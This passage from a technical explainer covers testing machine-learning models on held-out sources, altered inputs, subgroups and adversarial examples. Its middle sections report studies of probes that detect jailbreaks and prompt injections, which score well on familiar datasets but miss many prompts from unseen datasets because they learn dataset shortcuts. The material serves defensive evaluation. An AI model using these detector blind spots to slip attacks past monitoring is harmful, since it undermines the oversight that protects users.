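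More direct evidence shows that shortcuts persist in models that accept both images and text. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on images chosen because they contained a misleading feature, then tested them on types of misleading feature absent from the fine-tuning data. As the share of misleading images in that data rose from 0% to 100%, both models improved on the new misleading images but got worse on ordinary ones, a decline that testing only on misleading images would have missed. This may be because the models learned to avoid the obvious answer, which would be another shortcut.

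In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen warns against assuming that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use. Larger datasets contain more exceptions to any given shortcut, which probably explains much of the improvement they bring, but some conditions will still be rare in them. If a hospital wants to use a language model on its own records, a high score on a public medical benchmark is a reason to prefer that model to one that scores much lower. The benchmark is little help in choosing between two models with nearly the same score, and labelled records from the hospital would be better evidence.

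## What is learned by holding out a whole source, group or period?

Engineers building a network may have no labelled records from the hospital that will use it. If their data come from several hospitals, they can imitate this situation by keeping one hospital out of training and testing on it. This is cross-validation with folds split by source instead of at random, and it can expose shortcuts that random folds miss.

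Suppose five hospitals contribute 1,000 X-rays each, and the share of patients with the disease is 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. A network that has learned nothing about the disease can still recognise each hospital from the look of its scanner's images and give that hospital's more common diagnosis. Its accuracy under cross-validation with random folds will be 74%, because every hospital has images in both the training and test sets. If a whole hospital is left out of training, the network can't learn which diagnosis is more common there and does no better than guessing.

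Baygin and colleagues warn that a validation score can be stable and still measure the wrong thing. Even leave-one-out doesn't test how a model performs on images from a new hospital, because the training set contains 999 other images from the same hospital as each test image.

### Leave-one-group-out cross-validation

The procedure differs from k-fold only in how the analyst forms the folds. The analyst labels each example with its group, such as its hospital, and makes each group a fold instead of shuffling the examples. Each group's score is worth keeping as well as the average.

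The group should be whatever will be new when the model is in use.

| New in use | Held out |
|---|---|
| a patient | all of one patient's records |
| a hospital | all records from one hospital |
| prompts that other people wrote or collected | one whole dataset |
| a kind of attack | one whole attack family |
| next year's data | the latest period |

Periods need a different split from sources or groups because their order matters. If an analyst holds out 2023 and trains on 2022 and 2024, the model learns from data that would not have existed in 2023. The usual remedy is to train on everything before a cut-off date and test on what follows, then perhaps repeat this with a later cut-off.

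Much of the experience with such splits comes from domain generalisation, where researchers train models on several "domains", such as photographs and paintings, and test them on an unseen one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that researchers chose their settings in inconsistent ways and often didn't explain how, so some may have used the test domain to choose them. One method the paper describes is to leave out each training domain in turn, pick the settings with the best average score on the left-out domains, and retrain on all the training domains. The test domain isn't used to choose settings, so this is nested cross-validation with domains as folds.

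Their software, DomainBed, ran nine training methods on seven image datasets under the same rules. Ordinary training, which minimises the average error over the training examples, matched or beat the specialised methods. On PACS, it averaged 85.7% accuracy on held-out domains, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier result. WILDS, a 2021 collection of datasets by Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, instead fixes the held-out groups in advance. It includes the Camelyon17 tissue images, whose test set comes from a hospital not seen in training.

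### Malicious prompts from 18 datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a workshop paper by an author at the security company Zenity, applies the method to detectors of malicious prompts. Malicious prompts include jailbreaks, which are meant to get around a language model's safety training, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model processes, such as an email. The detectors are probes, mostly logistic regressions on a language model's internal activity.

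Fomin combined 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and merged two that shared a system prompt and a goal, which left 17 to hold out. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation with random folds, 0.997 on held-out test sets from the same datasets, and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. This means the probe ranked a random malicious prompt below a random harmless one 0.4% of the time with random folds and 8.8% of the time on unfamiliar datasets. Probes on three other language models also had AUROCs above 0.99 with random folds, but 0.920, 0.845 and 0.829 with whole datasets held out.

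For each of the six datasets that have official test sets, the table gives accuracy on that test set when the rest of the dataset is included in training, and accuracy when the whole dataset is held out.

| Dataset | Malicious | Own test set | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
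| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two accuracies for each dataset come from different prompts, so small differences between them mean little. Chance could easily explain the 2.5-point drop on deepset, which has only 116 test prompts, but not the drops of 17 to 25 points on test sets with thousands of prompts.

### Looking for the shortcuts

To find out what the probes had learned, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites the activations as a long list of features, of which only a few are active for any one prompt. Each feature ideally stands for one recognisable concept. A probe trained on these features gives each feature j a coefficient wⱼ. Fomin refitted the probe without each dataset i in turn and computed the feature's retention:

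```
rⱼ = min over datasets i of  wⱼ(without i) / wⱼ
```

A feature's retention is its lowest coefficient across refits that each leave out one dataset, divided by its coefficient with all the data. If the coefficient is 4.0 with all the data but drops to 0.12 without one dataset, its retention is 0.03. Fomin found a feature whose retention fell this low without the Jayavibhav dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest coefficients, Fomin classed the 14 (28%) with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. This share depends heavily on the cut-off, from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

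Low retention does not by itself show that a feature is a shortcut. If only one dataset contained attacks in a certain language, a feature that correctly detected them would also lose its coefficient when that dataset was held out. Removing all 14 features lowered the average AUROC on unfamiliar datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features compensated. Fomin therefore does not claim that the 14 features cause the gap.

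Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time on the sparse features and 89.1% on the raw activations that the main probe uses, compared with 5.6% for guessing among the 18 datasets. This shows that the information needed for a shortcut is present, but not that the probe relies on it.

As a remedy, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, then retrained the probes. Average accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one set of email attacks and fell by 34 points on a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools. The signals that identify the dataset and those that identify an attack seem to overlap, so deleting the first damages the second. None of six other standard remedies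 improved average accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

### Single-class datasets and pooled scores

The benchmark's composition could exaggerate the gap. Of the 17 datasets, six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. In these 11, any feature that identifies the dataset also identifies the label, so shortcuts raise scores on random folds more than they would if every dataset contained both classes.

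The other possible distortion comes from how Fomin computed the AUROC. A dataset with only one class has no AUROC of its own, so Fomin pooled the held-out scores from 17 different probes, which may use different scales. Suppose one probe scores the harmless prompts in its held-out dataset at 0.1 and the malicious ones at 0.4, while another scores them at 0.6 and 0.9. Both rank their own prompts perfectly, but the pooled AUROC is only 0.75, because the first probe's malicious prompts score below the second probe's harmless ones. Random folds largely avoid this problem because all five probes train on nearly the same mixture.

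Fomin answers the first objection with the mixed datasets. The average gap was 12.5 points across five of them, leaving out BIPIA, which is 95% malicious. This reply is hard to assess because Fomin does not name the metric. The gap rises to 41.1 points with BIPIA included, which cannot be a gap in the main probe's accuracy. That probe classified 63.1% of BIPIA correctly, so it cannot have lost more than 36.9 points there.

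The table above is better evidence. The Jayavibhav and Qualifire datasets each contain both classes, and each accuracy comes from a single probe, so the drops of 25 and 18 points do not depend on pooling. Part of each drop could still come from a change in the scale of the probe's scores, because Fomin used a fixed threshold of 0.5, but a company using a fixed threshold would have the same problem. Within single mixed datasets, where neither the threshold nor pooling matters, the AUROC ranged from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on SafeGuard. The gap is therefore probably real, but 0.084 is not a reliable measure of its size.

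### Spread across datasets

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026), a later paper from the same company, repeated the comparison with 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts. Fomin is one of its authors, so it is not an independent check. The linear probe's AUROC averaged 0.998 across five random folds, with a standard deviation of 0.0001. Across the seven held-out datasets that contained both classes, it averaged 0.814, with a standard deviation of 0.164.

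An engineer who took the small spread between random folds as a sign of robustness would have been badly wrong. Sampling error accounts for part of the larger spread between held-out datasets, but it is only about 0.02 on the smaller of the seven. The datasets also differ in difficulty, and random folds hide this because each fold contains the same mixture of datasets. The worst results were on a dataset of harmless conversations in which a model uses software tools. Each of the five kinds of probe that David and colleagues tried flagged more than 97% of these conversations as malicious.

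Their results also show that pooling scores can reverse the order of two probes. One kind of neural-network probe had an average AUROC of 0.844 over the seven datasets, and the linear probe had 0.814. When the scores were pooled, the neural-network probe had 0.747 and the linear probe had 0.796.

### Unseen families of attack

In the single-author preprint *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) held out kinds of attack instead of datasets. The detectors use summaries of network connections to classify each connection as harmless or part of an attack. Zaro trained two tree-based models and two small neural networks on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a standard network traffic dataset, and set each model's threshold so that about 1% of harmless connections would raise an alarm. Zaro then retrained every model without one of six attack families and counted how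 many of that family's connections it caught.

| Detector | Known attacks | Known attacks, deliberately altered | Unseen families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 22.8% |

The third column gives the lowest detection rate across several methods of altering known attacks within a limited budget. A detector that withstood such changes could still miss a new family. The same pattern appeared in a second traffic dataset, where Zaro tested three of the detectors and found detection rates on unseen families of 83.3%, 71.0% and 28.5%.

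The averages hide large differences between attack families. All four detectors caught every unseen distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a server with traffic, but XGBoost caught only 4% of the password-guessing attacks. Zaro suggests that the detectors caught the distributed attacks because the training data still included ordinary denial-of-service attacks, which look similar. The result thus depends on how the analyst divides attacks into families. Merging the two denial-of-service families, so that both were held out together, would probably have lowered the scores. Fomin found such a drop with prompts. Two datasets of openly harmful requests resembled each other, and accuracy on them fell from 71.1% when each was held out alone to 44.6% when both were held out together.

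The seed and the sample of training data mattered too. The transformer caught 88% of unseen botnet connections in one run and none in the other four. The random forest caught over 80% of unseen port scans, which search a machine for open entry points, in two runs and about a quarter in the other three. The botnet test had only 221 connections per run, but the port-scan test had 2,309, so a small test set can't explain the variation in the port-scan results. Analysts who hold out groups should therefore repeat at least some of the fits.

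Zaro also tried a split by time, training on the earliest 70% of each family and testing on the latest 30%. Detection of known attacks fell only from 99.9% to 96.2% for the convolutional network and by less for the tree models. But the dataset covers just five days, and every attack family appears in both parts, so the test data is much less novel than when a whole family is held out.

The choice of metric can hide these failures. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 on unseen port scans but caught only 10% of them at the chosen threshold. It scored most of the scans as more suspicious than typical harmless traffic, but less suspicious than the highest-scoring 1% of that traffic.

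### The cost of one fit per group

Holding out each of G groups in turn takes as much compute as G − 1 training runs on the full dataset, or G if a final model is then trained on all the data. This is the same as for k-fold with k = G, even if the groups differ in size.

Holding out a whole source, group or period takes little compute for probes on stored activations. Each of Fomin's logistic regressions took minutes. Zaro's main experiments with small detectors took 76 minutes on one GPU, including all five seeds. The compute needed quickly becomes prohibitive for large networks trained end to end. Holding out each of 17 sources in turn from a network like the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 would take 16.8 million GPU-hours, about twice what that whole project used. Searching for settings multiplies the number of training runs again, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks for their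 comparison.

Putting several groups in each fold reduces the number of training runs. With 17 sources, five folds take four full runs beyond the first instead of 16, and no source appears in both the training and test data of a split. Each model then trains on fewer sources, so the scores will usually be somewhat lower.

When retraining a large network for every source would take too much compute, an engineer can hold out a single source. The engineer chooses it before training, trains once on everything else, and tests on it at the end. This takes no extra training if the engineer releases that network. Adding the held-out source before release takes one more training run, and the score is then only indirect evidence about the released network.

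The result from a single held-out source may be untypical. Fomin's probe would have scored 99.6% if the held-out source had been Dolly, a set of harmless instructions, and 42.8% if it had been HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The best choice is usually the source that most resembles the expected use, even if it is difficult. Engineers should also avoid adjusting the network to do well on that source, because it then becomes a validation set. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used the test domain to choose each method's settings, they limited each method to 20 queries and said that the results were not a valid benchmark.

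Someone who did not train a model can test it on new sources without doing any training. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set the thresholds of three published prompt-injection detectors so that each flagged about 1% of the harmless prompts in one dataset, then ran them on other kinds of attack with the thresholds unchanged. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of the attacks, depending on the detector and the kind of attack. They also gave the missed attacks an average probability of at least 0.99 of being harmless, so their confidence gave no warning. But outsiders often can't confirm that a "new" dataset was absent from a detector's training data.

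### Few groups and future sources

The number of groups limits the precision of a grouped score much more than the number of examples does. The 17 accuracies of Fomin's probe average 80.6%, with a standard deviation of 16.4 points. If the datasets are treated as independent draws, the standard error of that average is 16.4/√17, or 4.0 points. If the 105,000 prompts were all independent, it would be only 0.12 points. Fomin's 95% interval for the pooled AUROC, from 0.911 to 0.915, is calculated as if the prompts were independent, so it is far too narrow to apply to new datasets.

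By the same rough calculation, the accuracy on one more dataset could be anywhere from about 45% to 100%. More prompts from the same 17 datasets would hardly narrow that range. With three or four hospitals, the average is even less certain, and the individual scores are more useful than the average. The engineer can investigate a hospital with an unusually low score.

All these calculations assume that future sources resemble past ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state this formally by assuming that the training and test domains are drawn from one "meta-distribution" of domains. The assumption is plausible for a company that sells a scanner program to one ordinary hospital after another. It is much less plausible for malicious prompts, because the public datasets are not a random sample of future attacks, and attackers change their methods when a detector blocks them.

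A held-out score can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Fomin notes that if the datasets share a method of construction, holding one out understates the drop in real use. In the other direction, Mosscap and the small dataset merged with it contain the benchmark's only attempts to extract a password, so holding them out tests the probe on a task absent from its training data, whereas a released probe would have trained on them. The low score may then reflect missing examples, which more data can supply, rather than a shortcut. Adding a few hundred of the held-out prompts to the training data and testing on the rest would show how quickly the score recovers, though a quick recovery could also mean that the probe has learned to recognise the dataset.

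## How is a trained model tested on altered inputs without retraining?

An engineer has to decide to hold out a data source before training starts, but can run a stress test on a finished model because the test changes only the inputs. The test might check, for example, that fog does not change the predicted class. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds of stress test.

| Kind of test | What goes in | What the tester computes | What a failure means |
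|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | a labelled test set, altered in one known way or collected differently | average accuracy, compared with the ordinary test set | the model relies on something that the shift changed |
| Contrastive | matched sets, each with an input and altered versions of it | how often the outputs in a set break a required relation | the output changes when it should not, or stays the same when it should change |
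| Stratified | an ordinary labelled test set, sorted by a feature such as skin type | a separate score for each group | a good average hides a group for which the model does badly |

### Corruption suites

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known shifted test, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. A program damages ImageNet's validation images in 15 ways, including noise, blur, frost and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. This gives 75 damaged copies of the validation set, and every image keeps its original label. Researchers may train on other distortions, but Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these 15.

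Some kinds of damage make images harder to classify than others, so the suite compares each network with a reference, the 2012 network AlexNet. For corruption c at severity s, let E be the tested network's error rate and E_ref the reference's. The corruption error is

```
CE(c) = Σ (s = 1 to 5) E(s,c)  /  Σ (s = 1 to 5) E_ref(s,c)
```

and the mean corruption error, mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions. Suppose a network's error rates on blurred images are 30, 40, 50, 70 and 85%, and AlexNet's are 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%. The sums are 275 and 350, so the corruption error is 79%. If the figure for fog is 60%, the mean over these two corruptions is 69%.

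Like effective robustness, a relative version of this measure allows for a network's ordinary accuracy, by subtracting the error on undamaged images from every term. If that error is 20% for the network and 40% for AlexNet, the relative corruption error for blur is (275 − 100)/(350 − 200), or 117%. The network makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on blurred images but loses more accuracy to the blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern in real networks. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7%, well below AlexNet's 100%, but was slightly less robust than AlexNet by the relative measure.

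Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, applied the idea to 11 open models that answer questions about pictures. They used 49 alterations, 42 of them at three severities, and two sets of multiple-choice questions: MMBench, which mostly tests perception, and the harder MMMU-Pro, which tests academic knowledge and reasoning. The severity of an alteration poorly predicted how much it lowered accuracy. On MMBench, the mildest "glass blur", which scrambles neighbouring pixels, lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average over nine models, while the strongest darkening lowered it by only 1.6. The worst alteration, a crude enlargement of the picture, lowered scores by up to 34 points.

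They also report that accuracy often failed to fall steadily as severity rose, in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. The MMMU-Pro figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because 61% of the graded alterations on that set lowered accuracy by a point or less. If an alteration had no effect and the results at the three severity levels differed only by chance, five of their six possible orders would fail to show a steady fall. Glass blur is a more convincing case, because its mildest setting lowered accuracy the most on both question sets.

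### Contrast sets, CheckList and metamorphic tests

A contrastive test checks the model's response to changes in each input, whereas a shifted test compares two averages. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Matt Gardner and colleagues define a contrast set as a sample of inputs close to an original one, each with its own correct answer. An expert might change "The film was long but never dull" to "The film was long and often dull", which turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one. The model passes only if it is right on every member of the set, so a model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 66% of sets of four.

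CheckList, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, borrows from software testing to organise such tests for language. It has three types:

- a minimum functionality test uses short labelled examples of one skill, such as handling "not",
- an invariance test makes a change that should leave the output alone, such as replacing one city's name with another in a complaint about an airline,
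- and a directional test makes a change that should move the output one way, so adding "I will never fly with them again" should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

Only the first type of test needs correct answers. The other two are metamorphic tests, which software engineers developed for programs whose correct output is hard to compute. For example, it may be hard to check that a route planner has found the shortest route through a large city, but adding a road to the map should never make the route longer. The tester picks an alteration T and a relation that the model's outputs f(x) and f(T(x)) must satisfy, then counts the violations. One such relation is that a more advanced cancer should not improve predicted survival, all else being equal.

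Hendrycks and Dietterich's second dataset, ImageNet-P, works without labels too. Each image becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames with tiny changes, such as a picture sliding sideways by one pixel at a time. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames for which the predicted class differs. With 31 frames and three changes of class, it is 3/30, or 10%. (For random noise, the comparison is with the clean first frame.)

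A label-free test cannot show that a network's answers are right. A network that labels every picture "toucan" has a flip probability of zero and passes every invariance test, so accuracy has to be measured as well.

### Changes that average accuracy hides

Two models can have the same accuracy before and after an alteration while differing greatly in how many answers changed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers go from right to wrong and another 100 go from wrong to right. The accuracy is unchanged, but a fifth of the cases now have a different outcome. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, sort each pair of predictions into five states:

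| State | Original image | Altered image |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful flip (h) | right | wrong |
| Correction (r) | wrong | right |
| Retained correctness | right | right |
| Persistent error | wrong | the same wrong class |
| Changed error (w) | wrong | a different wrong class |

The fall in accuracy is h − r, while the share of images whose predicted class changes is h + r + w, so accuracy can fall only slightly even when many predictions change. In Saxena and colleagues' tests on MMMU-Pro, evening out a picture's brightness levels caused 2.7% harmful flips and 2.6% corrections, so accuracy fell by 0.1 points although 5.3% of the answers changed between right and wrong. Turning pictures upside down lowered accuracy by 4.2 points but changed 12.4% of the answers in this way. Most of the corrections were probably luck, since the models were right on only 31 to 42% of the unaltered questions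 and many of their right answers may have been guesses.

Keeping the pairs also makes the comparison more precise. The standard error of the fall in accuracy is

```
sqrt( ( h + r − (h − r)² ) / n )
```

The standard error is 1.0 points for one model with those brightness figures and 532 questions. It would be 2.9 points with two separate sets of 532 questions.

Even flip rates do not capture changes in confidence. Suppose a hospital accepts a diagnosis when the network's confidence is at least 0.8 and otherwise sends the scan to a doctor. If a slight blur lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.6, the diagnosis may still be right, but a doctor now has to read the scan. Wei and colleagues point out that neither accuracy nor the count of flips records this, so the tester should store each image's prediction and confidence before and after the alteration.

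A small fall in accuracy can also mean that the model hardly uses the altered part of the input. Qwen3-VL-4B scored higher than normal on MMMU-Pro under 74% of the picture alterations. Its accuracy was only 7.1 points higher with pictures than without, so damaging them could do little to lower it. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) also notes that moderate damage can sometimes improve accuracy, and it selects test questions on which damage changes a model's behaviour. Removing the picture is a useful control because it shows how much of the score depended on it.

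### Accuracy by subgroup

Suppose a classifier is right for 95% of patients overall but for only 60% of a group that makes up 5% of the patients. Its accuracy for everyone else is (0.95 − 0.05 × 0.60)/0.95, or 96.8%. Raising the small group's accuracy to 96.8% would add only 1.8 points to the overall score, so an engineer who tracks that score has little reason to look for the problem. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy of any group, would be 60%.

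A random test set of 1,000 patients includes about 50 from the small group. The standard error of the model's accuracy on the group is then 6.9 points, so the measured accuracy would usually fall between 46% and 74%. An estimate this imprecise can show that something is wrong but not how bad it is. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points requires 384 patients from the group. A random sample would need about 7,700 patients to include that many, so it is usually easier to recruit from the group directly.

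Worst-group accuracy is too pessimistic when there are many small groups. If a classifier has a true accuracy of 95% in each of 20 groups, and each group has 50 test examples, the lowest measured score will average about 89%. Combining features quickly makes groups small. Four age bands, two sexes, six skin types and three cameras make 144 combinations, so 10,000 images would average only 69 per combination. The tester should name the groups that matter beforehand and check any surprisingly low score on new examples.

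Some groups have no label in the data. In a 2020 study, Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a network for detecting collapsed lungs did much worse on X-rays without a chest drain. The drain is a treatment, so the network did worst on patients who had not yet been treated. The dataset recorded only whether a lung had collapsed, so somebody had to look at the images again to find the pattern. Testers can also cluster the network's internal activity and look for clusters with many errors. Any cluster found this way needs checking on new images, since it may be due to chance.

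### Changing a language model's prompt

People ask a language model the same question in many ways, so a tester can vary the prompt without changing the right answer. Common changes are rewording the question, altering the format (capitals, spacing, or "Q:" for "Question:"), reordering multiple-choice options, and adding an irrelevant detail.

In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed only the format of prompts that contained a few worked examples, and the accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 points between formats. *GSM-Symbolic*, by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), turned problems from the GSM8k arithmetic benchmark into templates with changeable names and numbers. Scores varied between versions of the same problems, and adding an irrelevant clause lowered accuracy by up to 65%. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so these figures do not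 predict a current model's results, but they are a good reason to run the same tests on it.

Saxena and colleagues' results suggest that better reasoning does not remove this kind of fragility, at least for pictures. On unaltered MMMU-Pro questions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.2% when it answered directly, while a version trained to reason at length scored 50.0%. After the crudest enlargement of the pictures, the scores were 26.3% and 26.9%, so the reasoning version lost nearly all of its advantage. A watermark, the visual equivalent of an irrelevant detail, lowered the direct version's score by up to 4 points. Part of that loss may be unavoidable, since a watermark can cover something the question asks about.

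Reordering the options can expose guessing. Suppose a model answers 60% of four-option questions correctly in any order and picks the first option for the rest. Its average accuracy over four rotations of the options is 70%, because each guess is right in one rotation out of four. But it answers only 60% of the questions correctly in all four rotations.

Two controls make prompt tests easier to interpret. Many models generate text partly at random, so the tester should first run the unaltered prompt twice. If 6% of answers change between identical prompts and 8% change after rewording, that is little evidence that the model is sensitive to wording. The tester should also read some of the answers marked wrong, because a scoring program that searches for "(B)" may reject "The answer is B". Reporting only the best of 20 prompts inflates the score in the same way as choosing the best of 20 models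 on a test set.

### Computing, writing and checking

Stress tests take far less computing than retraining. ImageNet-C contains 75 altered versions of 50,000 images, so a full test takes 3.75 million forward passes, one per prediction. A standard training run of ResNet-50 goes through 1.28 million images 90 times, and each training pass takes about three times as much arithmetic as a forward pass. The full test therefore takes about 1% as much computing as a training run. Five-fold cross-validation takes as much as four full runs, because each of its five models trains on four-fifths of the data.

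Testing a large language model needs even less arithmetic relative to training. A million test answers of 1,000 tokens each would need about 0.002% of the arithmetic that went into pretraining Apertus on 15 trillion tokens, though processors run less efficiently when generating text than when training. Saxena and colleagues still needed about 189,000 answers per model, even with only a fifth of the questions from each dataset.

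People's time is often the larger expense. If an expert takes five minutes to write and check a contrast pair, 1,000 pairs take about 83 hours. A program can produce alterations with almost no human work, but somebody still has to confirm that they don't change the right answer. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity level of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) tests tables of data by adding random noise to the numbers, but it leaves categories such as gender unchanged because changing them would describe a different person.

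This problem may affect some of Saxena and colleagues' most striking results. They report losses on MMBench of 10.3 points from turning pictures upside down, 6.9 from mirroring them and 10.1 from inverting their colours, and treat these as failures on trivial changes. But the questions and the answer key stayed the same, so a model that correctly says what is to the left of the car in a mirrored picture, or what colour the car is in an inverted one, is marked wrong. The losses must therefore include some of these answers, and only checking the individual questions would show how many.

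Checking a random sample by hand shows how common it is for an alteration to change the correct answer by mistake. If a person checks 200 alterations and all of them preserve the answer, the true share of faulty ones is probably below 1.5%. An eight-point fall in accuracy would then be mostly real, but a one-point fall might be mostly due to faulty alterations.

### Choosing which inputs to label

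A company may have a million unlabelled images from its customers but only enough money to label 1,000. It will find more failures by labelling the images the network is most likely to get wrong than by labelling images at random.

The simplest method is to start with the images on which the network is least confident. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, explain that this can miss confident errors on unusual inputs. Their method compares each input with the training examples that produce similar activity in the network's second-to-last layer. An input gets high priority if another class is nearly as close as the predicted one, or if it lies far from all the training examples of the predicted class. They also cite studies in which an older approach, choosing inputs that activate as many parts of the network as possible, was only weakly related to finding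 errors.

The usual measure of such a ranking rewards early failures. With n inputs, m of which turn out to be failures, it is

```
APFD = 1 − (sum of the failures' positions) / (n·m) + 1/(2n)
```

If two of ten inputs are failures, ranking them first and third gives a score of 0.85, and ranking them last gives 0.10. Li and colleagues' method had the best score in 14 of 18 comparisons with 23 other methods on clean, corrupted and deliberately attacked inputs, and the second-best in the other four.

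Choosing inputs well saves even more when each test is physical. Wei and colleagues tested classifiers on photographs of images shown on a screen or in print, taken under many camera and lighting conditions. To choose images, they ran 18 digitally damaged versions of each one through a classifier and averaged the probability it gave to the right class. They picked the fifth of the correctly classified images with the lowest averages. Over 44 classifiers, this fifth contained 67% of the failures on mildly degraded screen photographs and 45% of those on photographs of prints. Choosing a fifth by confidence on the undamaged image found 58% and 36%, and a random fifth would find about 20%. Swapping the averages between images of the same class made the results worse, so the method does more than identify the difficult classes.

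Inputs chosen this way overrepresent failures, so the network's accuracy on them doesn't measure its overall accuracy. To estimate that, an engineer can sample both suspicious and ordinary inputs and weight each group's error rate by its share of the data. Suppose 10% of the images look suspicious, and the engineer labels 100 random images from that group and 100 from the rest. If the network gets 40 of the suspicious images and 2 of the others wrong, its estimated error rate is 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.02, or 5.8%. The standard error is 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for 200 images chosen at random, and the engineer finds 42 failures instead of about 12.

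### Why passing one suite says little about other shifts

Many methods for making networks robust randomly alter the training images. If those alterations resemble the ones in a test suite, the suite partly measures how well the network learned to handle alterations like those it was trained on. Eric Mintun and colleagues tested this in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021). They built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 made about as many errors on both suites. The table gives error rates in per cent.

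| Training method | ImageNet-C | New corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

Patch Gaussian adds noise to patches of the training images. It cut the error rate by almost nine points on ImageNet-C, which includes several kinds of noise, but by only about one on the new corruptions. The other methods kept more of their advantage, though AutoAugment's was small to begin with. Five networks that didn't rely mainly on altered training images showed no consistent decline, so it is unlikely that the new corruptions are simply harder.

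The choice of corruptions matters within a suite as well. Mintun and colleagues calculate that without two of their ten new corruptions, Patch Gaussian's error rate would be 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) describes a related problem: networks robust to one corruption tend to be robust to similar ones. Three of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions are forms of noise. A method that lowered the corruption error by 30 points on each of these and left the other 12 unchanged would improve the mCE by 6 points, and the average would not show that the gain came only from noise.

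Researchers now often report results on several suites. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) uses ImageNet-C, Mintun and colleagues' ten corruptions, 12 corruptions that imitate three-dimensional effects, and the ImageNet-C corruptions applied to a newer set of photographs. Using more than one suite gives better evidence, but they all consist of existing photographs altered by a program. A company about to change its cameras would learn more from a few hundred labelled photographs taken with the new ones.

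## What can tests say about worst-case and rare failures?

A corruption suite alters every image in the same fixed ways, regardless of the network's output. An attacker can instead use that output to choose a different change for each image. Inputs that make the network fail in this way can lie close to every test image without appearing in a held-out set or a corruption suite.

In a linear classifier, a deliberately chosen change to the input can have far more effect than a random change of the same size. Suppose the classifier takes a picture of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, multiplies each number by +1 or −1, and picks the class by the sign of the total. If somebody changes each number by a small amount ε, up or down at random, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically moves by √3072 × ε, or about 55ε. If somebody who knows the multipliers chooses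 the directions to push the total one way, the changes all add up and the total moves by 3,072ε, about 55 times as far.

Deep networks have the same weakness. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, an ordinarily trained network correctly classifies 94.78% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Its accuracy falls to 0.0% when an attacker may shift each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The held-out score does not measure this, because it is an average over unaltered images.

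### Searching for the worst input

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly to make the model get it wrong. The tester has to define "slightly". For CIFAR-10, the usual rule scales colour values from 0 to 1 and lets none of them change by more than ε = 8/255, which is called an ℓ∞ limit. The robust accuracy of a model f is then

```
share of test examples (x, y) with f(x + δ) = y for every allowed change δ
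```

Nobody can check every allowed change. Even in whole brightness levels, each of the 3,072 values has 17 options, which makes about 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of a single image. Testers search for a harmful one instead, usually by projected gradient descent. This resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the search adjusts the image to make the loss larger:

1. Start from the image plus a random change within the limit.
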